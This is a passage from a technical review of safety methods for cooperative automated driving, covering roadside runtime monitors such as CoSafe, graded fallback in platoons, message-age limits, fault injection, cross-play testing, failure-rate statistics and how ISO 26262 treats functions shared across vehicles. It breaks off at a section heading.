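Conflict analysis and reachable sets suit a planner that engineers build around them. Many driving systems use a large neural network to turn sensor data into a trajectory, and engineers cannot easily build a proof into such a network. A runtime monitor works outside the planner, checking each plan while the car drives and replacing any plan that fails the check.

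### The override pattern

If τ<sub>i</sub> is the trajectory that car *i*'s own software has planned and τ̂<sub>i</sub> is the monitor's replacement, the car drives

$$\tilde\tau_i=\begin{cases}\hat\tau_i & \text{if the monitor flags car } i \text{ as unsafe}\\ \tau_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The monitor leaves the planner unchanged, so a manufacturer can update the planner without redesigning the monitor. Safety then depends mainly on the check and the replacement, which should be easier to verify than the network. The fixed check in MIND-CAVs is a simple example, but it can only reject a plan, not supply a better one.

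The replacement can be as crude as emergency braking. *CoSafe* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two more flexible designs. REDriver corrects the planned trajectory, but it works only with Baidu's Apollo software, which has to be modified to use it. ARGUS requires no changes to the driving software. It takes over the trajectory when it detects a hazard and hands control back afterwards.

### Why a monitor in each car can end in deadlock

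Suppose two cars on crossing paths approach an intersection without signals, each with its own monitor. Both monitors detect the conflict and stop their cars. Any plan to move now conflicts with the other car's path, so both monitors keep their cars stopped. This prevents a crash, but neither monitor has a way to determine which car goes first.

The CoSafe paper measured this effect in InterDrive simulations with three driving systems (TCP, UniAD and VAD). The table shows total violations across all three. The last column is for CoSafe, the paper's own monitor, which runs on a roadside unit.

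| Violation | No monitor | ARGUS in each car | CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 296 | 61 | 20 |
| Ignored stop signals | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Deadlocks | 14 | 40 | 8 |
| Cars stalled for no reason | 20 | 14 | 1 |

ARGUS prevented about four in five collisions but nearly tripled deadlocks. Some of that increase is probably because cars that would have crashed now keep driving and can get stuck later. CoSafe's advantage in avoiding collisions is harder to interpret, because ARGUS uses only each car's own sensors while CoSafe has a wider view of the scene.

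### How CoSafe decides who gives way

CoSafe repeats the following steps several times a second:

1. Each participating car runs its own driving software and uploads the planned trajectory, its position, heading and speed, its next route target, and a grid of sensor features that represents the scene from above.
2. The roadside unit merges these grids with its own and predicts how everyone will move over the next three seconds. For a car that has uploaded a plan, it uses the plan instead of a prediction.
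3. It tests for four hazards. A collision hazard exists if a car's outline, enlarged by a margin, overlaps another road user's at any moment. A stop-signal hazard exists if a plan enters the area of a red light or stop sign without stopping there. A deadlock hazard is circular waiting among stopped vehicles. A stalling hazard is a car that stands still without waiting for anyone.
4. It flags every participating car that fails a test, and keeps the flag for a short time so that noisy predictions don't switch it on and off. For each flagged car, a neural network adapts a library of common manoeuvres to the scene. The roadside unit discards any result that would leave the road or hit an unflagged road user. It always keeps one more option, which is to brake at a constant rate.
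5. It searches for the cheapest combination of trajectories, one per flagged car, that do not conflict. A trajectory costs more if it strays from the car's route or comes close to others. When two paths cross, the car that would reach the crossing first has priority, and the roadside unit remembers that order so that it doesn't flip a moment later.
6. Each flagged car follows the trajectory it receives, and the others carry on with their own plans.

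CoSafe's deadlock test uses the path that a stopped car was planning just before it stopped, because the car's current plan may be simply to stay where it is, which conflicts with no other car.

If two participating cars conflict, CoSafe flags both, so a flag does not imply fault. It may let one car proceed almost as planned while the other slows. CoSafe cannot override human drivers, so an automated car has to adapt when it conflicts with a human-driven one.

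### Results with seven driving systems

The researchers ran CoSafe with seven driving systems on InterDrive's 46 routes and added traffic to the routes. The driving score, again out of 100, multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for violations.

| Driving system | Score alone | Score with CoSafe | Violations alone | Violations with CoSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 71.4 | 92.4 | 34 | 3 |
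| UniAD | 35.2 | 79.3 | 159 | 15 |
| VAD | 30.9 | 81.6 | 144 | 11 |
| LMDrive | 64.5 | 88.3 | 52 | 14 |
| CoDriving | 68.0 | 91.8 | 48 | 5 |
| CoLMDriver | 79.8 | 91.2 | 27 | 7 |
| Autoware | 42.6 | 78.6 | 28 | 5 |

Violations fell by 87.8%. UniAD and VAD account for most of the violations, but the reduction is still 82% without those two systems. The headline 70% gain in driving score is the average of the seven systems' percentage gains, so the weakest systems raise it. The average score rose from 56 to 86, or 54%. CoLMDriver, whose cars already negotiate with each other, gained 14%.

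About 30 collisions remained, or roughly one for every ten routes. This is far from a guarantee of safety, although InterDrive creates conflicts on purpose, so the rate is a poor guide to crash rates on ordinary roads. The paper doesn't report the spread across its five repetitions. CoLMDriver on its own succeeded on 72% of routes here and on 63% in the comparison by Huang's group, so small differences between systems are weak evidence that one is better.

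CoSafe also worked when cars in the same scene ran different software. With TCP, LMDrive and UniAD mixed, violations fell from 79 to 17.

CoSafe's F3 score for identifying unsafe cars was 0.930. F3 combines precision, the share of interventions that were necessary (84%), with recall, the share of violations that an intervention preceded (94%), and treats recall as three times as important. An intervention counted as necessary if a violation followed within three seconds in the run without CoSafe. The two runs probably diverge once CoSafe intervenes, so matching interventions to violations this way is approximate.

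When CoSafe had to intervene, its computation took 80 milliseconds on average: 28 for perception and prediction, 2 for the hazard tests and 50 for choosing trajectories. The researchers argue that this adds no delay, because the roadside unit works in parallel with driving software that takes between 169 milliseconds (TCP) and 4.8 seconds (CoLMDriver) per cycle. But the roadside unit cannot check a plan before the car has made it, so the check adds to the car's planning time. The 80 milliseconds also exclude the time needed for radio communication.

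Replacing parts of CoSafe, with TCP as the driving software, shows where the benefit comes from:

| Version | Score | Collisions | Deadlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 71.4 | 21 | 4 |
| Roadside sensors only, no uploads from cars | 78.4 | 14 | 5 |
| No tests for deadlock and stalling | 84.3 | 2 | 9 |
| Each flagged car takes its own best trajectory | 57.3 | 82 | 1 |
| Cars choose in order of arrival | 83.0 | 18 | 2 |
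| Conflicting cars brake for a random time | 71.8 | 26 | 8 |
| Full CoSafe | 92.4 | 2 | 1 |

In the fourth row, with the same view of the scene but no joint choice, the monitor caused nearly four times as many collisions as it was meant to prevent, because it sent cars onto new paths that conflicted with each other. The random rule also did badly. It is a poor way to resolve conflicts between moving cars, but this result doesn't rule out random tie-breaking between cars already at a standstill.

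### When CoSafe's assumptions fail

The design is intended to keep the scene safe from one step to the next if perception and prediction are accurate and the tracking error is bounded, but the paper does not prove that it does.

Prediction is the weakest of these assumptions. CoSafe checks a single predicted path for each human driver, so it shares the weakness of planners that treat a forecast as certain. The next cycle can correct an error, but by then the cars have less room to react. Every car in the area also depends on the same merged picture, so one missed cyclist can mislead all of them. CoSafe's check depends on neural networks that are themselves hard to verify, which weakens the usual argument for the override pattern.

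Uploads can be false as well as late. The roadside unit uses an uploaded plan in place of its own forecast, so a car that uploads a harmless plan and drives differently will pass the tests while other cars receive trajectories through the space it is about to occupy. A safer design would treat the space covered by either the uploaded plan or the independent forecast as occupied, though it would intervene needlessly more often. Manufacturers would also have to agree on the format of the sensor grid. The researchers avoided this problem by using the same network to produce the grid in all seven systems.

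Outside the roadside unit's range, cars follow their own plans. A car that leaves that range halfway through a manoeuvre also loses the agreed order of priority.

Tracking errors matter most when one car's path depends on another's braking. A car at 14 metres per second that brakes at 4 metres per second squared stops in about 25 metres. If ice limits its braking to 2 metres per second squared, it needs 49 metres and may slide into the conflict zone that CoSafe has just sent another car through.

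The monitor can also be wrong when all its inputs are good. CoSafe keeps the braking option even if braking would lead to a collision, and it brakes every flagged car if it finds no better combination. This often turned a likely crash into a deadlock. None of its candidate trajectories involves reversing, so it probably could not have cleared the Austin standoff either.

A needless intervention is more dangerous when it moves a stopped car than when it brakes a moving one. Needless braking delays the car and risks a rear-end collision. But the stalling test can make CoSafe move a car that has stopped for a pedestrian whom the roadside unit has not detected. Nothing on board checks the replacement trajectory, although ETSI wants vehicles to be able to reject roadside instructions. A sensible compromise would let the car refuse only by braking, since other cars' trajectories depend on it not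 doing anything more aggressive.

If a car doesn't receive CoSafe's replacement plan, it follows its own software's plan, which CoSafe had rejected. Suppose CoSafe tells one car to go and another to yield, and each message has an independent 30% chance of being lost. In any one cycle, there is a 42% chance that only one car receives its instruction. In the tests, this loss rate raised TCP's violations only from 3 to 8, compared with 34 without a monitor, probably because the next instruction soon arrived. Delays of 250 and 500 milliseconds led to 8 and 12 violations. The tests disrupted only the messages to the cars, not the uploads. A car could protect itself by briefly continuing on its last assigned trajectory and then slowing, instead of returning at once to the rejected plan.

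### Stepping down to safer levels of cooperation

Older projects monitored the quality of the information instead of the plan. KARYON, a European research project, proposed a safety kernel, a small trusted component that chooses how closely vehicles may cooperate. *A kernel-based architecture for safe cooperative vehicular functions* (2014) gives a function several levels of service, and the kernel uses safety rules to manage the level while the vehicles drive, so that not everything has to be designed for the worst case. *Vehicular coordination via a safety kernel in the gulliver test-bed* (2014) demonstrated the idea on scaled vehicles, which agreed on a common level. They need to agree because a car that relies on its neighbour's messages to keep a short gap is in danger if the neighbour has stopped cooperating.

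SafeCOP, a later European project that ran from 2016 to 2019, covered boats and hospital robots as well as cars. *Safe Cooperating Cyber-Physical Systems using Wireless Communication*, by Pop, Scholle and colleagues, describes the project's runtime manager, which checks contracts. Each contract pairs an assumption with a guarantee, for example that a merge is safe if the other car's messages are fresh. If an assumption fails, the manager disables the cooperative function and switches to a degraded mode. The paper sets out the project's approach but reports no test results. It warns that useful degraded modes are hard to design because stopping is often not appropriate. Stopping in a live highway lane, for example, can be dangerous.

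A platoon, a line of vehicles that follow each other closely, provides a clear example of graded fallback. In *PlatoonSAFE*, a simulator built by Hasan, Gorospe and colleagues, each vehicle rates its radio links to the leader and to the vehicle ahead as good, fair or poor, based on the time since the last message. The table simplifies the rules and gives the gaps between vehicles at 100 km/h.

| Link quality | What the vehicle uses to follow | Gap |
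|---|---|---|
| Both good | Messages from the leader and the vehicle ahead | 5 m |
| Vehicle ahead fair, leader good | The same | More than 5 m |
| Leader poor | Messages from the vehicle ahead, plus its own sensors | About 16 m |
| Both poor | Its own sensors only | About 35 m |

The steps keep the platoon from breaking up at every brief loss of the link, but they take time. A vehicle that slows at 1 metre per second squared and then speeds up at the same rate needs 11 seconds to widen its gap from 5 metres to 35. The manager therefore has to start widening the gap while the link is only fair, well before the vehicle needs the extra room.

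In *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System*, Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal follow the same rule as the strictest remedy for false messages: outside information can make a car more cautious but never less. Their car has default, cautious and fallback states. A radio warning of a hazard can move it into the cautious state, in which it slows gently and avoids lane changes, but only its own sensors can trigger the fallback.

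Suppose a car drives at 130 km/h, its sensors detect hazards at 150 metres, and it responds to a radio warning by slowing to 90 km/h at 2 metres per second squared. Slowing takes 170 metres, so the car acts on warnings about hazards between 150 and 320 metres ahead. When its sensors then detect the hazard, it can stop by braking at 2.1 metres per second squared instead of 4.3. If the warning was false, the car has lost a little time, and if no warning came, it is no worse off than a car without a radio. Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal conclude that the car is at least as safe as it would be without the warnings. This safety argument is stronger than CoSafe's, but the method doesn't help two cars decide who goes first.

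### How old a message may be

A fallback must begin early enough to work, so the age of the information, the time to compute a response and the time to carry it out must together be shorter than the time left to act. *Unreliable V2X communication in cooperative driving* (Thunberg, Bischoff and colleagues, 2021) calls this remaining time the safety time and gives an efficient way to calculate it for a planned manoeuvre, so that a car can compare it with the expected age of the messages.

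In the worked merge, the ramp car could still stop before the conflict zone if it braked hard within 0.65 seconds. A CoSafe cycle seems to last 0.25 seconds, so a new hazard may go undetected for that long, and the computation takes another 0.08 seconds. That leaves about 0.3 seconds for radio transmission and brake response. With the 0.5-second delay from the CoSafe tests, the instruction would arrive too late.

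The possible error grows quickly with age. If the sender began braking at rate *a* just after its last message, and that message is now Δ seconds old, the sender is behind its announced position by

$$\tfrac12\,a\,\Delta^2$$

until it comes to a stop. At 8 metres per second squared, this is 1 metre after half a second, 4 metres after one second and 16 metres after two. The sender is also 8 metres per second slower after the first second, so the gap to a car behind it is closing fast.

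*Vehicular Communication for Cooperative Driving* (Bischoff, 2022) uses the age of received information in planning instead of as a cut-off. For each trajectory a car receives, it computes a second, delayed one that assumes the sender has braked as hard as possible since its last message, and it keeps clear of both. In one example, an oncoming car travelling at 10 metres per second is due to leave the conflict zone after 7 seconds. If the latest information from that car will be two seconds old by then, a car waiting to turn across its path enters 1.5 seconds later than planned. The expected age depends on distance, channel load and how often the cars send messages, so the extra margin can shrink as they approach each other.

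In the RSS formula for car following, a late message has the same effect as a longer response time. *Emergency braking with ACC* (Sidorenko, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) derives formulas for how much a radio warning can shorten the safe gap for cars with adaptive cruise control.

All these limits depend on the receiver calculating a message's age correctly. *LAST-V2X* (2026) tests safety applications with shifted timestamps, which cause the receiver to miscalculate a message's age even when it arrives on time. If the sender's clock is one second ahead of the receiver's, a message that is 1.2 seconds old appears to be only 0.2 seconds old.

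Long gaps between messages are the other danger. *Mode 0* (2026) simulated a heavily loaded channel on which vehicles sent safety messages every 100 milliseconds and chose their own transmission slots by the usual C-V2X method. Information was less than about 240 milliseconds old 95% of the time, but the longest gap in a run averaged 841 milliseconds, which is longer than the 0.65 seconds the ramp car has. If the car began its fallback after 300 milliseconds of silence, it would still have about 350 milliseconds to brake, and on this channel it would only occasionally start the fallback unnecessarily.

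## How multi-vehicle coordination is tested

The calculation that a ramp car can wait 300 milliseconds for a message and still stop assumes that its brakes respond as expected and that the highway car behaves in a way the designers anticipated. Engineers test such assumptions first in simulation, where a run costs almost nothing, and last on public roads. As the tests become more realistic, engineers can do fewer runs, and it gets harder to arrange for another car to send false information.

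### From simulation to public roads

In a scenario simulation, software moves every vehicle through a traffic scene, so engineers can make any declaration false without risk. Fan and colleagues ran 45 episodes with 90 vehicles each. Removing the exchange of intentions increased collisions and cut the share of vehicles that got through the intersection from 97.5% to 90.8%. Measuring the effect of false intentions would require programming them into the simulation, which Fan and colleagues did not do.

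Simulating radio communication together with traffic shows how intentions go out of date. Molina-Masegosa and colleagues connected their highway simulation to ns-3, a program that models radio networks. The host moved into a different lane from the one it had negotiated for in 2.1% of attempts at 10 vehicles per kilometre per lane, and in 4.9% at 25 vehicles. These failures were not programmed in, but arose because the traffic changed after the cars had agreed.

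The radio model needs as much care as the traffic model. In *LAST-V2X*, assuming that buildings weaken the signal by 1 decibel per metre instead of 5 raised the share of a simulated town's roads within radio range from 48% to 96%. Yet most current methods assume ideal or simplified channels on which every message arrives, according to *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition* (2025).

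Scaled testbeds use small physical cars. *Semi-Cooperative Planning in Mixed Human-Autonomous Environments* (Buckman, 2023) describes MIT's MiniCity, a tenth-scale city with intersections and several automated model cars that people can also control through an interface. Buckman used it to measure how perception errors affect driving and to train a network that detects failing drivers.

Scaled-down cars reproduce the effects of delays from real radios and computers, but not the limits of tyre grip. If a tenth-scale car drives at 2.5 metres per second to represent 25, it travels 1.25 metres during a half-second message delay, which correctly represents 12.5 metres at full scale. But an emergency stop at 8 metres per second squared becomes 0.8, which small tyres manage easily, so the model car doesn't skid. Scaled tests of false or broken declarations seem to be missing from the published literature,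 so scaled testing is the layer with the weakest recent evidence.

Engineers can avoid real crashes when testing a full-size car on a closed track by simulating the other vehicles. In *Mitigating Degradation Attacks in Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Intention Sharing*, Gupta, Ard and colleagues (2026) had a real car follow a simulated one along a 230-metre test lane, with messages passing through a real roadside unit and a real car radio. They first flooded the roadside unit with junk traffic, which delayed messages by 0.1 to 2 seconds. They then reproduced such delays in 13 scenarios, running each with one simulated car ahead and again in a chain of three vehicles.

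When the car received only the leader's status, it crashed into the simulated leader in seven trials with each arrangement, mostly once delays exceeded about a second. When it received the leader's planned motion, it never crashed. The plan covered 16 seconds, so a two-second-old message still described the next 14. A version that also corrected for each message's age avoided crashes too, but braked and accelerated harder.

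This is the best physical evidence that shared intent protects against late messages. It provides little evidence about wrong intent, because the leader shared its true plans. Gupta and colleagues list inaccurate intentions and unexpected emergency manoeuvres among the remaining collision risks.

Tests on public roads show how real partners behave, but engineers cannot responsibly broadcast a false plan there to see what happens. Wang's highway drives measured only how many intent messages arrived. A trial of *OmniV2X* (2026) ran a cooperative planner on a real automated car, but the messages were virtual, with a simulated delay of 100 milliseconds. The useful numbers from public roads therefore concern inferred intent, such as Cruise's crash rate in left turns. There seem to be no results yet from public roads in which one car acted on another's declared plan.

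### Putting faults into intent

Fault injection means breaking something on purpose and watching what the system does. For declared intent, four faults cover most of the ways a message can mislead the ramp car:

| Fault | How to inject it in the merge | What the ramp car should do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong manoeuvre | The highway car declares that it will move left and then stays in its lane | Notice that no gap is opening and merge behind |
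| Late message | The declaration is two seconds old when it arrives | Work out its age and allow for what the highway car could have done since |
| Changed plan | The highway car starts to make room, then accelerates, and no update follows | Still have room to stop or drop behind |
| Missing partner | The highway car has no radio, or its radio fails halfway through | Merge using its own sensors |

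*LAST-V2X* is the closest thing to such a test so far, but it injects faults into status, map and traffic-light messages rather than declared plans. In one fault, which resembles an unannounced change of plan, the light turns red but the messages keep arriving on time and still show green.

Only seven of 50 test scenarios with faults led to a failure, because the safety applications usually detected late or missing messages and stopped relying on them. Wrong information that looked current was more likely to change what the car did. If the same holds for declared intent, tests that only delay or drop messages will miss the most dangerous fault.

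Some faults are too weak to test anything. If a sender transmits every *T* seconds with a normal delay *L*, then losing *k* messages in a row makes the receiver's information at least

$$kT+L$$

seconds old, and up to *T* seconds older by the time the next message arrives. Suppose messages leave every 0.1 seconds and take 0.02 seconds to arrive, and an application accepts information up to 0.3 seconds old. After one lost message, the age peaks at 0.22 seconds, which the application accepts as normal. After two, it peaks at 0.32 seconds, but it exceeds the limit only for the last 0.02 seconds before the next message arrives, so the application may not react. After three, it stays above the limit for 0.12 seconds, which should trigger the fallback. Intent messages that leave only once a second exceed this limit even when none is lost, so they need a longer one.

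A crash after an injected fault also isn't necessarily caused by that fault. The researchers therefore ran a twin of each test car through the same traffic with perfect information. They attributed a test car's failure to the messages only if its twin did not fail. In 60 of 112 scenes, the test car made at least one decision based on wrong information, but this caused a failure in only one scene.

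The clearest result came from tests in which only one car had a radio. Two cars approached a crossing on conflicting paths. When both had radios, the later one yielded in all ten runs and they stayed at least 12.7 metres apart. When only one had a radio, the closest approach averaged 5.6 metres and the cars touched in two of ten runs, exactly as when neither had one. A manufacturer that tests only pairs of equipped cars would miss this. If cars had radios at the rate that China's new cars had C-V2X in early 2026, almost every encounter would involve at least one car without a radio.

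*Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions* (2026) describes a similar tool for deliberate attacks. It links the false message, its delivery, the driving decision and the resulting movement in one simulation, so an engineer can trace a crash back to the message and see how the attacked vehicle's reaction affects other vehicles.

### How performance falls as errors grow

Few studies increase an error step by step and measure the result. Those that do increase delay, loss or imprecision, and none seems to increase the share of false declarations.

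Planners that use roadside data appear to be barely affected by these errors. In *Defer to Plan* (2026), the average distance between the planned and recorded paths rose by 4.0% under the heaviest position noise, from 0.599 to 0.623 metres, and by 2.3% when roadside data arrived 600 milliseconds late. *OmniV2X* had an average error of 0.85 metres when messages arrived half a second late, and 0.87 metres when the roadside data omitted 30% of objects and had a detection error of half a metre.

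These averages are a poor guide to safety. The rise of 2.4 centimetres in *Defer to Plan* could mean that every plan shifted slightly, which is harmless, or that one plan in a hundred ended up 2.4 metres off, which could cause a crash. The cars in such tests also don't drive their plans, so small errors can't grow.

Results are less reassuring in tests where the cars drive. Gupta's status-only car behaved normally with delays under 100 milliseconds, but longer delays raised its speed-tracking error by up to 93%, compared with at most 5% for the car that received plans. CoSafe, the roadside monitor, also let through more violations as its instructions arrived later. *Assessing the Safety Impacts of Cooperative Awareness for Automated Driving* (2025) based the accuracy of its position messages on real recordings and found more crashes with these messages than with ideal ones at urban intersections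 with blocked views. Fan's intersection is the exception, since losing half of the messages about position and speed mostly slowed the cars down.

### Testing with strangers

Even a test that includes the right faults can give misleading results if the cars rely on conventions that other vehicles don't share. The drop in a policy's score from self-play, where it meets only copies of itself, to cross-play, where it meets policies from other training runs, shows how much it depends on such conventions.

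The usual cross-play test pairs policies that differ only in random seed, so it doesn't show whether policies written by different programmers would work together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested this in the cooperative game Yokai. They wrote 22 versions of one training method, which differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, and kept the 11 that played well with themselves. Policies from the same version scored 4.89 together on average, and policies from different versions scored 4.85, so the programming details hardly affected the scores.

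This is encouraging, but the tested method is designed to stop policies from forming arbitrary conventions, and every version used it. Two carmakers would first have to agree to use such a method. They would also differ in sensors, rewards and training traffic, which the experiment kept the same.

Driving studies give mixed results. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, driving policies did well with partners from other training runs. But in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) found that cars trained purely by self-play collided in 1.0% of scenes with copies of themselves and in 2.7% of scenes with replayed recordings of human drivers. The cars were at fault in 2.1% of scenes with the recordings, and adding 30 minutes of human driving data to the training cut this to 0.7%, which suggests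 that unfamiliar conventions caused many of the crashes.

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* tested a self-play planner in three kinds of traffic. The planner scored 59 out of 100 in traffic controlled by a self-play policy, 45 among cars that follow a simple car-following formula, and 37 among replayed human drivers. The researchers attribute this 38% drop to overfitting to training partners. But a planner built on the car-following formula, which had no training partners, dropped 41% between self-play traffic and replayed humans, from 21 to 12. Much of the self-play planner's drop is therefore probably due to harder traffic rather than overfitting.

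To separate the two explanations, a test has to cross every policy with every kind of partner, and the number of combinations grows quickly. If five manufacturers each have three software versions on the road, there are 15 versions and

$$\frac{15\times 16}{2}=120$$

pairings, counting each version with itself. Of these, 90 pair different manufacturers, 15 pair two versions from the same manufacturer, and 15 pair a version with itself. A manufacturer that tests only its current version with itself covers one of the 120. If it matters which car is on the ramp, there are 225 combinations, and if three cars meet, there are 680 possible groups. Each new release that joins the others adds another 16 pairings.

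### What a clean record proves

Suppose that a pairing fails in a share *p* of merges. The chance of *n* independent merges without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. IntNet had no collisions in 100 test episodes with two cars, so its failure rate there could still be as high as 3%, or about one crash in 34 episodes. Even if Gupta's 13 failure-free scenarios were a random sample of delays, which they were not, the failure rate could be as high as 21%.

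The table shows how many failure-free runs are needed to rule out a given failure rate, and how long they would take on a track at five minutes a run, with testing day and night.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean runs needed | Time on a track |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 10 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2.9 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 285 years |

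Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 for each of the 120 pairings would take 360,000 runs without a failure, or 3.4 years on a track. A single failure in *n* runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so Cruise's one crash in 123,560 left turns is compatible with a true crash rate as high as 1 in 26,000.

Running enough trials is easier in simulation. Cornelisse and colleagues report that current simulators run at 300,000 steps a second or more on one consumer graphics card. At that speed, simulating 30 million ten-second merges between two cars, with ten steps a second for each car, would take less than six hours. But these simulators are fast because they leave out camera images, radio and most of what makes real sensing difficult. They can bound the failure rate of the simulated merge very tightly, but that bound applies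 to the road only as far as the simulation is accurate.

The runs also have to be independent. In Fan's tests, one rival controller had no collisions in 45 episodes of 90 vehicles each. Vehicles in the same episode share the same traffic, so only the episodes can be counted as independent runs, and the controller could still produce a collision in up to 6.4% of episodes. Counting all 4,050 vehicles as independent would give a misleadingly low bound of 0.07% per vehicle.

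Cross-play pairs policies with one another, so results that share a policy are not independent. Wolski and colleagues found a case in which three of eight policies were weak. Pairing all eight with one another would give 28 results, 18 of which would include a weak policy, making the whole method look worse than it is. They therefore used each policy in only one pairing per version when they calculated confidence intervals, which gives fewer results but keeps them independent.

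### Finding rare crashes sooner

Importance sampling makes dangerous events common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Suppose the highway car brakes hard in 1 of every 1,000 merges and the ramp car crashes in 2% of those, so the true crash rate is 1 in 50,000. In 10,000 ordinary runs, an engineer would expect 0.2 crashes and would probably see none. If the engineer instead makes the highway car brake hard in half of the runs, about 100 of them end in a crash. Each crash then counts only as much as the situation is common on real roads:

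$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[\text{crash}_i]\;\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}=\frac{100}{10{,}000}\times\frac{0.001}{0.5}=\frac{1}{50{,}000}$$

*P* is the probability of situation *x* on the road, and *Q* is its probability in the test. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to collect 100 crashes.

The method depends on knowing *P*. If drivers really brake hard in 1 merge in 200, the true crash rate is five times the estimate, and the test would not reveal the error. For false declarations, nobody knows *P*, because hardly any cars declare their plans yet. The sum also leaves out any situation that the test never generates, so if an engineer didn't think to include frozen messages, the estimate will be precise but will omit that risk.

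Adversarial search looks for failures without regard to their probability. In *LAST-V2X*, the search changed the timing and size of each fault, the vehicles' distances and speeds, and the share of vehicles with radios, and it spent more effort on scenarios that came close to a crash. It found failures in 23 of the 43 scenarios where the original fault had not caused one, usually within eight runs. A language model then read the results and rewrote the test descriptions, which produced failures in two more. In one case, the traffic-light message had frozen only after the car had decided to stop, so the model moved the freeze earlier and the car drove through the red light. The two methods raised the number of scenarios with failures from 7 to 32 out of 50.

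The search chose scenarios because they were bad, much as InterDrive's routes create conflicts on purpose, so that 64% is not a crash rate. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety, because it can only vary what its designers allowed. Most of the search runs in *LAST-V2X* used a simplified simulator, so engineers would have to reproduce the failures in a better one. Such searches are mainly useful for showing what to fix and for supplying dangerous situations for importance sampling to weight.

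### What simulators leave out

Simulated human drivers are usually too well behaved. Many tests use the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that makes each car follow its lane, speed up towards a target speed and keep a gap to the car ahead. These simulated drivers don't wave others through, close a gap out of spite or signal left and turn right. A planner can perform well in such tests by adapting to this regular behaviour. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found that a planner that follows its lane and checks for collisions beat several learned planners on one widely used benchmark, which suggests that the benchmark hardly tests interaction.

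Replaying recorded drivers restores realistic behaviour, but the replayed drivers cannot react to the test car. A driver recorded following another car at a safe distance will run into the back of a test car that brakes a little earlier than that car did. This is probably why about a fifth of the collisions with replayed humans in Cornelisse's tests were not the test car's fault. Replays are especially misleading in tests of intent, because a recorded highway driver cannot respond when a car merging from the ramp requests room or edges over.

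Simulators often give each car the exact position of everything around it, which hides the errors that turn a sound plan into a bad one. Such errors can be large, as with Fan's predictor of human intentions, which recognised 92% of the non-aggressive drivers but only 66% of the aggressive ones, even though the simulator had generated all of them from a few preset styles.

A good score can hide deadlock even when the simulation is accurate. Fan and colleagues report results for a rule that lets every automated car go. Its average crossing time was 30.4 seconds, compared with 35.3 seconds for their own method, but the average covers only vehicles that got through, and 30% of vehicles under the rule never did. If every unfinished vehicle counted as taking the full ten minutes of the episode, the average would be about 201 seconds for the rule and 49 seconds for their method. Fan and colleagues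 point out this flaw.

Collision rates have the opposite weakness, because a controller can keep them low by leaving cars stopped. In the same table, 7% of vehicles did not finish under the controller with no collisions. Most of the remaining failures of Wei and colleagues' self-play policy were timeouts, so a test that counted only crashes would have missed most of them. The reward used in training can have the same weakness. If it subtracts one point for a crash and nothing for waiting, a car can satisfy it by waiting forever at a four-way stop.

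## How safety standards treat a function shared by several vehicles

Before engineers test how often a manoeuvre fails, they have to decide which failures to look for and how reliable each part must be. Safety standards set out how to do this. ISO 26262, the best established of them for road vehicles, covers one vehicle at a time, but a crash at a merge may be caused by a fault in another manufacturer's car.

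### Where the assessment stops

ISO 26262 applies to an "item", meaning a system or combination of systems that provides a function, or part of one, at the vehicle level. Engineers can easily define the item for ordinary braking, because the pedal, controller and brakes are all in one car and one company chooses every part. A merge that relies on declared intent also depends on the highway car's planner, clock and radio. The ramp car's manufacturer did not build those parts, cannot inspect them and may not hear about a software update that changes them.

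The highway car's manufacturer has little reason to look for the problem either. *A Functional Safety Assessment Method for Cooperative Automotive Architecture* (Kochanthara, Rood and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from a platoon whose lead vehicle has a human driver. If the lead vehicle sends a wrong reading of its own acceleration, it drives on normally but the follower may crash, so an analysis of the lead vehicle alone would probably miss the danger. Similarly, a false "I will brake" does the highway car no harm until the ramp car acts on it.

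### Two ways to draw the line

*Functional Safety for Cooperative Systems* (Nilsson, Bergenhem and colleagues, 2013) compares two solutions. One keeps each vehicle as a separate item. Messages then come from outside the item, so each vehicle has to treat them as untrusted input and stay safe whatever they contain. A manufacturer can do all of this work itself, and the approach fits SAE's position that automated driving should not need cooperation to be safe.

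If a car treats messages as untrusted, the radio link cannot count as a backup for anything on board. Even when a message from the highway car confirms the gap that the ramp car's radar detects, the radar has to be as reliable as if there were no message. This approach also fits poorly with prescriptive cooperation, the class in which Wang and colleagues place their roadside monitor, CoSafe. A car cannot follow CoSafe's trajectory as instructed and also treat it as untrusted.

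The alternative is to treat the whole group as one item. The radio link can then serve as a backup, but a failure can injure people in several vehicles at once. Nilsson and colleagues therefore proposed an extra severity class and a new top Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), ASIL E. The levels in ISO 26262 run from A to D, and D demands the most rigorous development and testing. They expected engineers to reach ASIL E with existing methods, by splitting a requirement between independent parts. ISO did not adopt the idea, and the 2018 edition still stops at D.

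The larger problem is organisational, because someone has to take responsibility for the shared item, see every manufacturer's design and repeat the analysis when any design changes. A single project can do this for its own platoon, but when two unrelated vehicles meet at a ramp, no one is responsible for the item they share.

### Rating a false declaration at the merge

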